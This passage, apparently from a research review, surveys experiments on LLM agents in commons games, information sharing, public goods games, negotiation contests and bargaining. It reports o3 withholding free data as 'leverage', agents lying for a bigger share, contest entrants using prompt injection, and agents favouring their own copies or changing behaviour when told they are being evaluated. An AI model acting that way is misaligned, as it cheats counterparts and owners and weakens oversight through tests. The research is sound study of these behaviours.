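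Newer models need this help less. Silverio and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on a larger reasoning model's output, could sustain the shared resource. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

Van Erven and colleagues also tried several other prompts, including one based on the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose a society's rules without knowing which position in it they will hold. Across the prompts, older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones performed better when the limits were only implied.

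However, GovSim is a poor place to test a veil of ignorance. As *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, all its agents have the same role and the same right to harvest, so no agent has a special position to disregard. The prompt might matter more in a simulation like the one that paper introduces, where one agent has the right to take everything left in the pool.

### Newcomers and mixed groups

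An agreement among copies of one model may not hold when an agent with different goals joins. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33% and the average catch from 66 tons to 35. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

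Curvo and colleagues mixed models that had succeeded at the lake with GPT-4o-mini, which had failed.

| Group | Average survival (months) |
| --- | --- |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |

The GPT-4o-mini agents overfished in the first month and cut back after the other agents explained the problem. In groups with three or more GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish population usually collapsed before that conversation could help. GPT-4-turbo groups did worse than DeepSeek-V3 groups with the same number of GPT-4o-mini agents, even though both models had survived every run without GPT-4o-mini agents in the group.

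In one conversation, two agents agreed on a catch limit that seemed reasonable but would have emptied the lake even if every agent had kept to it. After a GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20 tons, a DeepSeek-V3 agent suggested a limit of 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent agreed. But if the other four agents had caught 10 tons each that month, the lake would have recovered only to 80 tons. Five catches of 10 tons a month would then have reduced it to 60 tons the next month and 20 the month after, and emptied it in month four. In practice, the stronger agents caught less than their share when the lake needed time to recover, so they gave up some of their own catch because of the others' mistake.

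### When helping costs nothing

In the lake simulation, an agent gains a little by overfishing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* studied a setting without that incentive. Ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company that has 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and regional market data. Each agent starts with its own set of pieces and always has two tasks, each of which requires four pieces. A public directory shows who holds each piece. Agents can request and send pieces without limit or penalty, and the sender keeps its copy.

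The prompt tells all agents to cooperate and to maximize the company's total revenue. An agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits, so sending a piece to another agent does not affect it. The best approach is simple. An agent should ask for everything it needs, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. A program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

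A model could fall short of 204 because it can't follow this procedure or because it won't help the others. To separate these causes, the experiment automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent all the useful requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of 204.

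| Model | No automation | Software asks | Software answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when software answered its requests, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. It did very badly when it had to supply information to others. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the opposite, better at supplying information than at asking for it and submitting tasks.

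The models' private thoughts support this reading of o3. A phrase search found explicit withholding or talk of leverage in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The search counted every use of the word "leverage", including harmless ones, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. One o3 agent wrote that some data would be "a great bargaining chip". The game had no market and no reason to trade, so o3 had turned free sharing into a negotiation, which could then break down.

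The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling is much weaker. Only 0.1% of its thoughts contained such language. When software made the requests, o3-mini answered about three quarters of them but submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had every piece. When software answered the requests, o3-mini submitted all such tasks. The automatic requests went to every holder of every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have been overwhelmed. In that version, even o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had every piece. The test therefore measures a mix of willingness to help and ability to handle many messages.

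### Three remedies for withholding

The same study tested three changes. "Less information" hid the other agents' revenues, the public system notices and the agent's own earlier thoughts. "Explicit policy" added the three-step procedure to the prompt. "Bonus" paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it sent, compared with $10,000 for a completed task. The percentages are again shares of 204 tasks.

| Model | No change | Less information | Explicit policy | Bonus |
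| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 79% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 55% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 65% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 58% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 57% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 32% | 37% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 21% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 12% | 10% | 7% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* concludes that unwilling models need incentives and that models that struggle with the task need explicit instructions. o3's result fits this, but GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which the study also classes as unwilling, gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. This isn't surprising, because the instructions not only explained how agents could complete their own tasks but also told them to send what others asked for.

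The bonuses can also total $4,000 for a task that needs four pieces from other agents, and the experimenters paid them from outside the company's revenue. At that rate, 100 tasks would cost $400,000 in bonuses. The extra 66 tasks brought in about $656,000, so paying o3's agents to share would still have been worthwhile.

The effect of hiding information is harder to judge because the experiment hid three things at once. Hiding them helped several models, perhaps by making the task seem less competitive. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do worse, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

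Capability and performance were essentially unrelated across the eight models (a correlation of 0.16), despite the study's title. o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a strong model, performed best. Larger groups made the problem harder. With 20 agents instead of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of the best possible output fell only from 79% to 73%, while DeepSeek-R1 completed about the same number of tasks even though twice as many were possible.

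### Groups that can choose to punish

Agents in GovSim can criticize an agent that overfishes but can't fine it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents can reward and punish each other at their own expense. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent joins either a group with sanctions or one without. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's fund, which grows by 60% before the members share it equally. If all seven are in one group, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 of each token it puts in.

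Members of the sanctioning group then have another 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment takes three from the agent punished. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes. The agents can't talk, and their labels change every round, so none can build a reputation.

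Punishment creates a second dilemma because everyone benefits if free riders learn to contribute, but the agent that punishes them gives up some of its own payoff. Each agent would therefore rather leave the punishing to another. The results below are averages over all rounds.

| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
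| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

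The five reasoning models contributed less than the four non-reasoning models. Groups of o1-mini agents drifted toward contributing nothing, and the agents explained that free riding maximized their own payoff. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about as much as people had in a 2006 experiment with a similar design, where the average was 18.3 tokens. But those people gave 1.66 punishments per reward, while every model preferred rewards.

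Punishment reduced the surplus that contributions created. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. With an average contribution of 12.6, o3-mini's high-effort agents should have earned about 47.5 tokens each without punishment. They earned 37, which is less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Llama's agents contributed five tokens more than GPT-4o's but earned less, which suggests that even occasional punishment greatly reduced their earnings.

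The experiment also can't show that the sanctioning group caused cooperation, because agents chose in every round whether to join it. Models inclined to contribute may have been more likely to join. Joining didn't guarantee high contributions, since o3-mini at medium effort always joined but contributed only about half its tokens. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini played only one run each, so their figures are rough.

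Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones in the lake simulation but worse in the public goods game. This may be because an agent that reasons carefully sees that emptying the lake of fish would ruin its own future catches, but also that it loses money on each token it contributes in the public goods game. This explanation remains untested, because the studies also used different models and prompts, and agents could talk only in the lake simulation.

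### Contests

In all these simulations, the researchers wrote the prompts and chose the groups. A contest lets many people build agents, then tests the agents against partners their builders did not choose.

The Concordia contest took place at the 2024 meeting of NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Concordia is Google DeepMind's software for running simulations in ordinary language. Agents describe what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. The scenarios ranged from haggling over prices to collective action problems, such as whether workers should join a strike. To do well, an agent had to find opportunities for mutual gain with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations.

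*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reported that agents in the contest fell far short of what reliable cooperation would require, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Groups in the lake simulation had similar trouble when their survival depended on persuading an overfisher to cut back in time.

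Researchers at MIT ran a much larger competition on negotiation itself, in which entrants wrote prompts for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues report that warm agents, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, tended to reach more deals and get better results. Dominant agents were good at claiming a large share for themselves, but dominance was associated with long conversations, which often ended without a deal. Some entrants also used prompt injection, in which messages trick the other side's model into following them as instructions.

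These findings are correlations. Someone who writes a warm prompt may also explain the task more clearly or set more realistic limits, and either could be the reason for the extra deals. A controlled experiment could settle whether warmth itself prevents breakdowns, but such experiments usually cover only a few models and opponents the researchers chose.

A contest shows how an agent copes with a wide range of strategies, including tricks that researchers might not have thought to test, such as prompt injection. A remedy that works between two honest agents might fail when one agent uses prompt injection against the other. But contest results depend on who enters. A soft bargainer can do well against other soft bargainers and badly a year later, when entrants have learned to exploit it.

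The TERMS-Bench results showed that an agent can miss more deals than another and still earn more for itself. A contest that ranks agents by their own earnings can therefore reward an agent that causes breakdowns and leaves its partners with less.

Researchers could combine the two methods by taking the agents from a finished contest and running each one twice against the same opponents, once with its original prompt and once with a single change to it. This would show whether the change prevents breakdowns against many independently written strategies. But because the opponents would be fixed, the test wouldn't show how their builders would respond to the change.

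## Who gains when an intervention works?

An intervention that prevents breakdowns can still leave one side with less, as full disclosure did with some models and binding contracts did with Claude in one game. Even ordinary messages can change how the surplus is divided. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, messages raised the overall deal rate slightly, but when copies of GPT-5-mini negotiated with each other, messages lowered the buyer's share of the surplus from 51.3% to 41.9%. For Google's mid-tier and flagship models, messages shifted the split toward buyers. An average over all the models would partly hide both shifts.

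### Stronger agents and weaker counterparts

An owner can reduce breakdowns by switching to a better model, since weak models miss many deals through simple mistakes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* whether the other side benefits too. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and up to ten agents at a time. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty, or decided together which projects to fund. The researchers varied how strongly the agents' interests conflicted and how capable the agents were. They measured capability with ratings from LMArena, where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better.

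More capable agents raised joint efficiency, but they also took more from weaker agents. The change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current models. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two weak agents create a gain of 70 and get 35 each. One owner then switches to a stronger model, which raises the total by a fifth to 84 and takes 60% of it. The stronger agent now gets about 50 and the weaker one about 34, slightly less than before. The weaker agent would have needed about 42% of the new total to break even.

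Researchers need a standard of fairness before they can call a result exploitative. For items and treaties, a Princeton thesis of the same title (April 2026) uses the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Suppose one possible deal gives the two sides gains of 60 and 50, and the only other gives them 90 and 30. The first is the Nash solution because its product is larger (3,000 versus 2,700), even though the second has the larger total. By this standard, an agent that gets 90 has gained 30 more than is fair. For shared projects, the thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which each agent contributes according to how much it values the project.

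Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that differences in capability affected treaty bargaining less than the other two games. The thesis, however, reports the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and in "diplomatic accords", which appears to be the same treaty game, so the milder effect in treaties is less certain than the general finding. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that greater capability did not bring steady improvement when competition was intense, and that a larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve bargaining results.

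Capability is also only one influence on the split. When Liang and Xu replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini and kept the GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell only from 37.9% to 35.2%. Between companies, capability was a poor guide to who would get more, since Alibaba's flagship was the weakest seller. The discount factors in the prompts mattered far more, accounting for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain. Owners can choose their agents' discount factors, so an owner in a hurry could tell her agent to bargain as if she had plenty of time, which would help her at the other side's expense without a change of model.

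### The same aid for every agent

Giving both sides the same help isn't neutral if one side needs the help more. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on negotiation cases from business-school courses. They ran each model with and without scaffolding, which is extra software that structures a model's work. Their scaffolding made an agent track what both sides seemed to want and plan its goals and tactics for each round.

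In one case, each model negotiated several terms of a job offer with a copy of itself. The table shows the average joint gain, on a normalized scale, for eight of the models. Pairs of business students averaged 0.874.

| Model | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.842 | 0.934 |
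| ERNIE-4.5 | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

GPT-5 had little room to improve, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 each gained more than 0.1. The gap between the best and worst of these models fell from 0.21 to 0.11.

Self-play can't show which models gain at others' expense, so Zhu, Cui and colleagues also had different models negotiate with each other. They estimated each model's skill from the difference between the two sides' shares, adjusting for each side's role and who spoke first. With scaffolding, these estimates moved closer together. In the cases with several terms, ERNIE-4.5 and Grok-3-mini became competitive with much stronger models, although GPT-5 stayed in the lead.

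Whether a strong agent's owner should welcome this depends on how much the total grows. Say a strong and a weak agent create 80 and split it 60/40, for gains of 48 and 32. If scaffolding raises the total to 92 and changes the split to 54/46, the strong agent gets about 50 and the weak one about 42, so both gain. But if they are haggling over a single price, scaffolding can't raise the total from a deal, so any increase in the weak agent's share comes from the strong one unless more of their negotiations succeed. With scaffolding, the deal rate rose for some models and fell for others. Some models also got worse at arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 57% in the cases with several terms, perhaps because the extra notes gave it too much to keep track of.

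An intervention that changes the split may still be worth using. Lying was common in these negotiations, and agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a larger share. If an intervention made false claims easy to check, those agents would probably lose some of their advantage. Many people would consider the new split fairer, but an agent that lies often might well refuse to take part.

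### Choosing an agent that others also do well with

Owners will choose the agents that earn them the most, so it matters whether those agents also benefit the other side. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), studied this choice as a "meta-game", in which each owner's move is to pick an agent. They had agents negotiate over a set of items that each side valued differently, and used the results to estimate what owners would earn from each choice of agents. They then calculated equilibria, in which no owner could earn more by switching agents.

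The agents were compared by three measures. Regret is how much an owner loses by not using the best available agent, welfare is the total gain, and a division is envy-free if neither side would rather have what the other received. Welfare and envy-freeness can conflict. If Alice values a bike at 60 and a lamp at 40, and Bob values them at 90 and 10, the total is largest when Bob takes the bike and Alice takes the lamp. But Alice would rather have the bike, so this division is not envy-free.

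In a comparison of nine language-model variants, some simple rule-based agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o best combined welfare and fairness and were also the hardest to exploit. An owner who chose one of them to protect herself would therefore also have helped the other side. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, so a remedy tested only among accommodating agents could look fairer than it would in a market with a few hard bargainers. More detailed strategic advice in the prompt reduced obvious mistakes.

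These are old models, and their ranking may not hold for newer ones or other games. *GLEE* (2024), the collection of games that Madmon and Tennenholtz later used, found that no single model produced the most efficient and fairest results against every other model, and that results depended heavily on which two models were paired.

### A market for real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how a gap in capability between agents can affect trades of goods that people own. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee received $100 to spend and a Claude agent. The agents posted offers in a chat channel, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

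Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the only one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Anthropic didn't tell participants about this difference until they had completed a survey.

On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

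If a sale would have happened anyway, the seller's extra dollars come from the buyer. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents, but some of those may have displaced deals that a Haiku agent would have made, since only one agent can buy a given snowboard. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the stronger model got better prices, but much weaker evidence that it prevented negotiations from breaking down.

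Participants didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. If people had no real preference, a difference at least this large would still occur about a third of the time.

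An owner who doesn't notice that their agent got a worse price won't object to the intervention that caused it. Satisfaction surveys therefore can't show that an intervention leaves everyone better off, so researchers need to record the actual payoffs. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Companies may check their agents' prices much more carefully.

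Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. The $6 difference was not statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices. In this market, the choice of model mattered more than the tone of the instructions.

### Testing whether the split stays the same

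To test whether an intervention changes how the surplus is divided, researchers need to run the same negotiations with and without it and compare what each side gets. They also need to swap roles, because one role may be easier. In one *PieArena* case, students always sold a property and GPT-5 always bought it. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus, but we can't tell how much of this came from being the buyer. In a job negotiation where students played both roles, they took 53.8%, and the difference from GPT-5's share was not statistically significant. That case also had more terms to settle, and the students had just been coached for it, so the different result may not be due to the change in roles.

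Other evidence suggests that roles matter a lot. When two companies' flagship models negotiated in Liang and Xu's experiment, swapping the buyer and seller roles moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. In *GLEE*'s bargaining games, people did considerably worse than language models in one role and significantly better in the other. An apparent ten-point effect could therefore come entirely from who played which role.

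After swapping roles, researchers should report the split separately for openers and responders, and for stronger and weaker models, because averaging all the results can hide who gains. With disclosure, for example, the buyer's average share could stay near 50% even if most deals favored whoever opened.

Tests also need to vary the disagreement outcomes. Suppose the machine is worth 400 to the seller and 500 to the buyer, and agents without help settle at 450 on average. A mediator that always proposes 450 then looks neutral. If the seller has another offer of 440, however, the surplus is only 60, and agents without help might settle at 470, for a gain of 30 each. If the mediator still proposes 450, the seller gains 10 and the buyer 50. The mediator has taken away most of the benefit of the seller's outside offer, and a test with only the original values would have missed this.

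Each side's average payoff should also include the failed negotiations, as in the accounting at the start.

Finally, a test has to be large enough to detect a shift in the split. Liang and Xu found that more reasoning effort raised discounted efficiency without a statistically significant change in the buyer's share. The intervention may have left the split unchanged, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a real change. In the property negotiations, scaffolding raised GPT-5's average share, but the increase was not significant and the comparison covered only 68 deals. If shares typically vary by 20 points around their average, the margin of error with that many deals is about 9.5 points either way. To reduce it to two points, researchers would need about 770 deals in each condition. Language models make an experiment of that size affordable, though it would be hard to arrange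 with students.

### Deals that would otherwise have failed

Even a large test can mislead if it compares only completed deals. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, a gap of $5.55. But for the same item, an Opus buyer saved only an estimated $2.45. Much of the gap may therefore come from differences in the items sold. An intervention that reduces breakdowns creates a similar selection problem, because it changes which negotiations end in a deal.

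As the first section showed, rescued deals that close on lopsided terms can make the average split less equal even if no other deal changes. They can also hide a real loss. The next table gives an invented example of 100 negotiations, each with a surplus of 100.

| | Negotiations | B's average gain before | B's average gain after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would have closed anyway | 60 | 40 | 30 |
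| Close only with the intervention | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Fail either way | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Completed deals only | 60 before, 90 after | 40 | 40 |
| All negotiations | 100 | 24 | 36 |

B loses 10 in every deal that would have closed without the intervention. B's average share of completed deals stays at 40% only because the deals that close because of the intervention give B a larger share. An owner of B who faces a random mix of these negotiations should still accept the intervention, because her average gain rises from 24 to 36. But an owner whose negotiations nearly always succeed without it would be worse off.

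Researchers can restart a negotiation between language models many times from the same prompts and values, with and without an intervention, which they can't do with human negotiators. They can first measure how often each starting position leads to a deal without the intervention. They can then use the positions that nearly always lead to a deal to see how the intervention affects deals that would have happened anyway, and the positions that usually fail to see the terms of the deals it makes possible.

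Many positions will close in some runs and fail in others. Researchers can still calculate limits on how much the intervention changes B's gain in deals that would have closed anyway. Suppose 60 of 100 runs close without the intervention, with an average gain of 40 for B, and 90 close with it. B gains 30 in a third of those 90, 40 in another third and 50 in the rest. If the intervention never prevents a deal, 60 of the 90 would have closed anyway, though nobody knows which. B's average gain in those 60 is 35 if they are the worst for B and 45 if they are the best. The average effect on them is therefore between a loss of 5 and a gain of 5, so the test can't establish whether the intervention is neutral.

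Researchers could avoid most of this problem by intervening only after talks have failed. Deals that close without help would then keep their original terms, as long as the agents don't expect help. Agents that do expect it may demand more from the start. Researchers could test this by telling half of the agents about the intervention in advance and comparing the two groups' demands.

### Tests of safe Pareto improvements

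A safe Pareto improvement is designed to leave nobody worse off, but researchers have hardly begun to test this with language models. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment on safe Pareto improvements when they published their work on surrogate goals in April 2026. There appear to be no published tests of renegotiation programs with language-model agents.

This example uses invented numbers to show why it matters to both sides that an agent gives in to a threat to burn money as often as to a normal threat. Suppose Bob's market is worth 300 to both Alice and Bob, and Alice can spend 100 on advertisements that would cost Bob 500. The table shows average payoffs compared with no threat.

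| Alice's threat | How often the agent gives in | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the advertisements | 40% | 60 | −420 |
| Burn the money | 40% | 60 | −120 |
| Burn the money | 10% | −60 | −30 |
| Burn the money | 60% | 140 | −180 |

The accuracy of the surrogate goal determines both whether it prevents harm and how it affects the split between Alice and Bob. If the agent gives in to the threat to burn money as often as it would to the original threat about the advertisements, Alice's payoff is unchanged and Bob saves 300. If it gives in less often, Alice does better by going back to the original threat, and Bob loses the protection. If it gives in more often, Bob still does better than under the original threat, but Alice takes more than before.

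Oesterheld and colleagues measured side effects as well as accuracy, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might, for example, waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The three-step method changed the agents' choices by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by slightly over 5% when models reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when they didn't.

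The researchers partly created the behavior that the agents had to preserve. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones, so the researchers wrote prompts that produced more varied and sensible responses. The experiment also tested only the agent under threat. No second agent chose whom to threaten or how, so the researchers could not observe whether a threatener would accept the surrogate.

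For more complicated cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest directly measuring how much other agents can extract with surrogate threats and with normal ones. This would test split-neutrality as well as accuracy. Researchers could test renegotiation similarly by letting agents set their demands and fallback plans with and without a clause that makes conflict less destructive. They would need to record opening demands as well as final payoffs, since an agent that expects a milder conflict may demand more.

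## What can these tests show about more advanced systems?

The experiments so far have tested current models in small games whose rules the models did not write. DiGiovanni is concerned with later systems that might bargain over computing power, legal settlements or the values of a successor that both sides must trust. The games differ from such bargaining in several ways, and each difference weakens some conclusions more than others.

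### Goals that come from a prompt

An agent in these games usually pursues whatever goal its prompt gives it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool doesn't reach 120, an equal share of which is 20 per agent, a catastrophe destroys everybody's remaining units with a probability that the researchers set from 0 to 100%. When the probability is zero, every contribution is wasted. The table shows how much each agent contributed in that case.

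| | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and a stated goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The original prompt did not specify the agents' goal. Adding a statement that only their own final cash payoff mattered nearly eliminated the waste in two models and cut it by about three quarters in a third model.

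The models that broke more than half of their promises were instructed to maximize their payout, and they might have kept more of them with a different prompt. This weakens conclusions about how cooperative or ruthless a model is. A system with more settled goals of its own could keep its promises or break them. Conclusions about mistakes depend less on the prompt, because an agent that misreads its own limit will bargain badly whatever its goals.

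### Stakes that are only points

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten should not change how a player plays if it cares only about payoffs. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using five models and 10,000 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. They used ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original payoffs. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more after reading "You are selfish" than after reading "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after reading "You are cooperative".

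People also react to the size of the stakes, but the effect is usually modest. These models seem to respond to payoff sizes partly as they would to a change in the prompt's wording. We should therefore be careful about comparing cooperation rates between studies with different payoffs, and about any finding on how large a payment must be to change behavior. A $1,000 bonus nearly tripled o3's output in the information-sharing company, but we can infer little from that about what would motivate a later system. Comparing two conditions with the same payoffs is safer, though not completely safe, because the effect of the persona instruction also changed with the payoff scale.

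### Games that models have read about

Language models were probably trained on thousands of discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and may repeat the textbook answer instead of working out what to do. Hiding a game's name isn't enough to show which they are doing. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording, without their game's name or words like "disaster", most contributions hardly changed. But a model could still recognize the game from its payoffs, or default to an equal split, which it can apply to games it has never seen.

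Familiarity matters most when interpreting the good results with contracts and mediators, because those experiments used well-known dilemmas for which the agents may already have known a sensible arrangement. It matters less for haggling over private values, which has no standard answer to remember. Familiarity can also make a remedy look unnecessary, as when models that ruined a simulated lake kept a shared house clean.

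### Does the partner count as the same agent?

Most of these games record whether an agent cooperates but not why. Andrew Perrault and Bryan Wilder tried to find out why in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026). They told GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 that each was one of many model instances that earn credits by doing tasks. Each instance had to pay 10 credits per round for its computing, and would be shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. The agent then faced four kinds of choice, each between two packages that set the work and pay for itself and another model.

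| What was at stake | What the agent could give up | What the other model would get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credits | A number of credits that the researchers varied | 40 credits |
| The agent's survival | The 1 credit it needed to avoid shutdown | 10,000 credits |
| The other model's survival | 100 credits | The 1 credit it needed to avoid shutdown |
| Type of work | Some of the tasks it preferred | More of those tasks |

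For Claude, which preferred variety to any one kind of task, the last choice was about who got the more varied work.

The researchers also varied the description of the other model. It could be the agent's own "continuation", a "fork" of it, a copy with a different history, or a different model. In three versions, they added that the different model had similar goals, had similar capabilities, or had mostly spent its spare resources on video games. They also used three settings. In the first, the other model would not learn of the choice. In the second, future partners could see the choice. In the third, they told the agent that this was a simulated evaluation used in training, repeated many times, and that the reward was the average number of credits earned.

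In the private setting, GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and valued credits for other kinds of partner less. It often accepted its own shutdown so that a continuation would receive credits, but almost never did so for a fork, although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. Publicity made it more generous with credits and tasks, which suggests a concern for reputation, but did not make it more willing to accept shutdown or to spare the other model. GLM behaved similarly, though it placed some value on the survival of every kind of partner.

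Claude was generous to nearly everyone. It valued others' credits as highly as its own, let itself be shut down to save others, and hardly reacted to publicity. The exception was the model that played video games, which Claude was more willing to let shut down.

In the evaluation setting, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM became much less cooperative, while Claude began to favor its own copies. This could be a reaction to being tested, but the paragraph that introduced the evaluation also told the models that credits were their reward, so we can't separate the two effects.

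Perrault and Wilder warn that framing can change these models' behavior dramatically and that their results may not predict behavior elsewhere. The difference between a "continuation" and a "fork" is a particular problem for bargaining experiments because many of them pair copies of one model. A phrase that leads an agent to see its partner as itself could prevent a breakdown that would occur between strangers.

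### Noticing the test

Perrault and Wilder also counted how many of 400 responses from each model mentioned that the situation might be a test, a simulation or otherwise artificial.

| | Private choice | Public choice | Told that it is an evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

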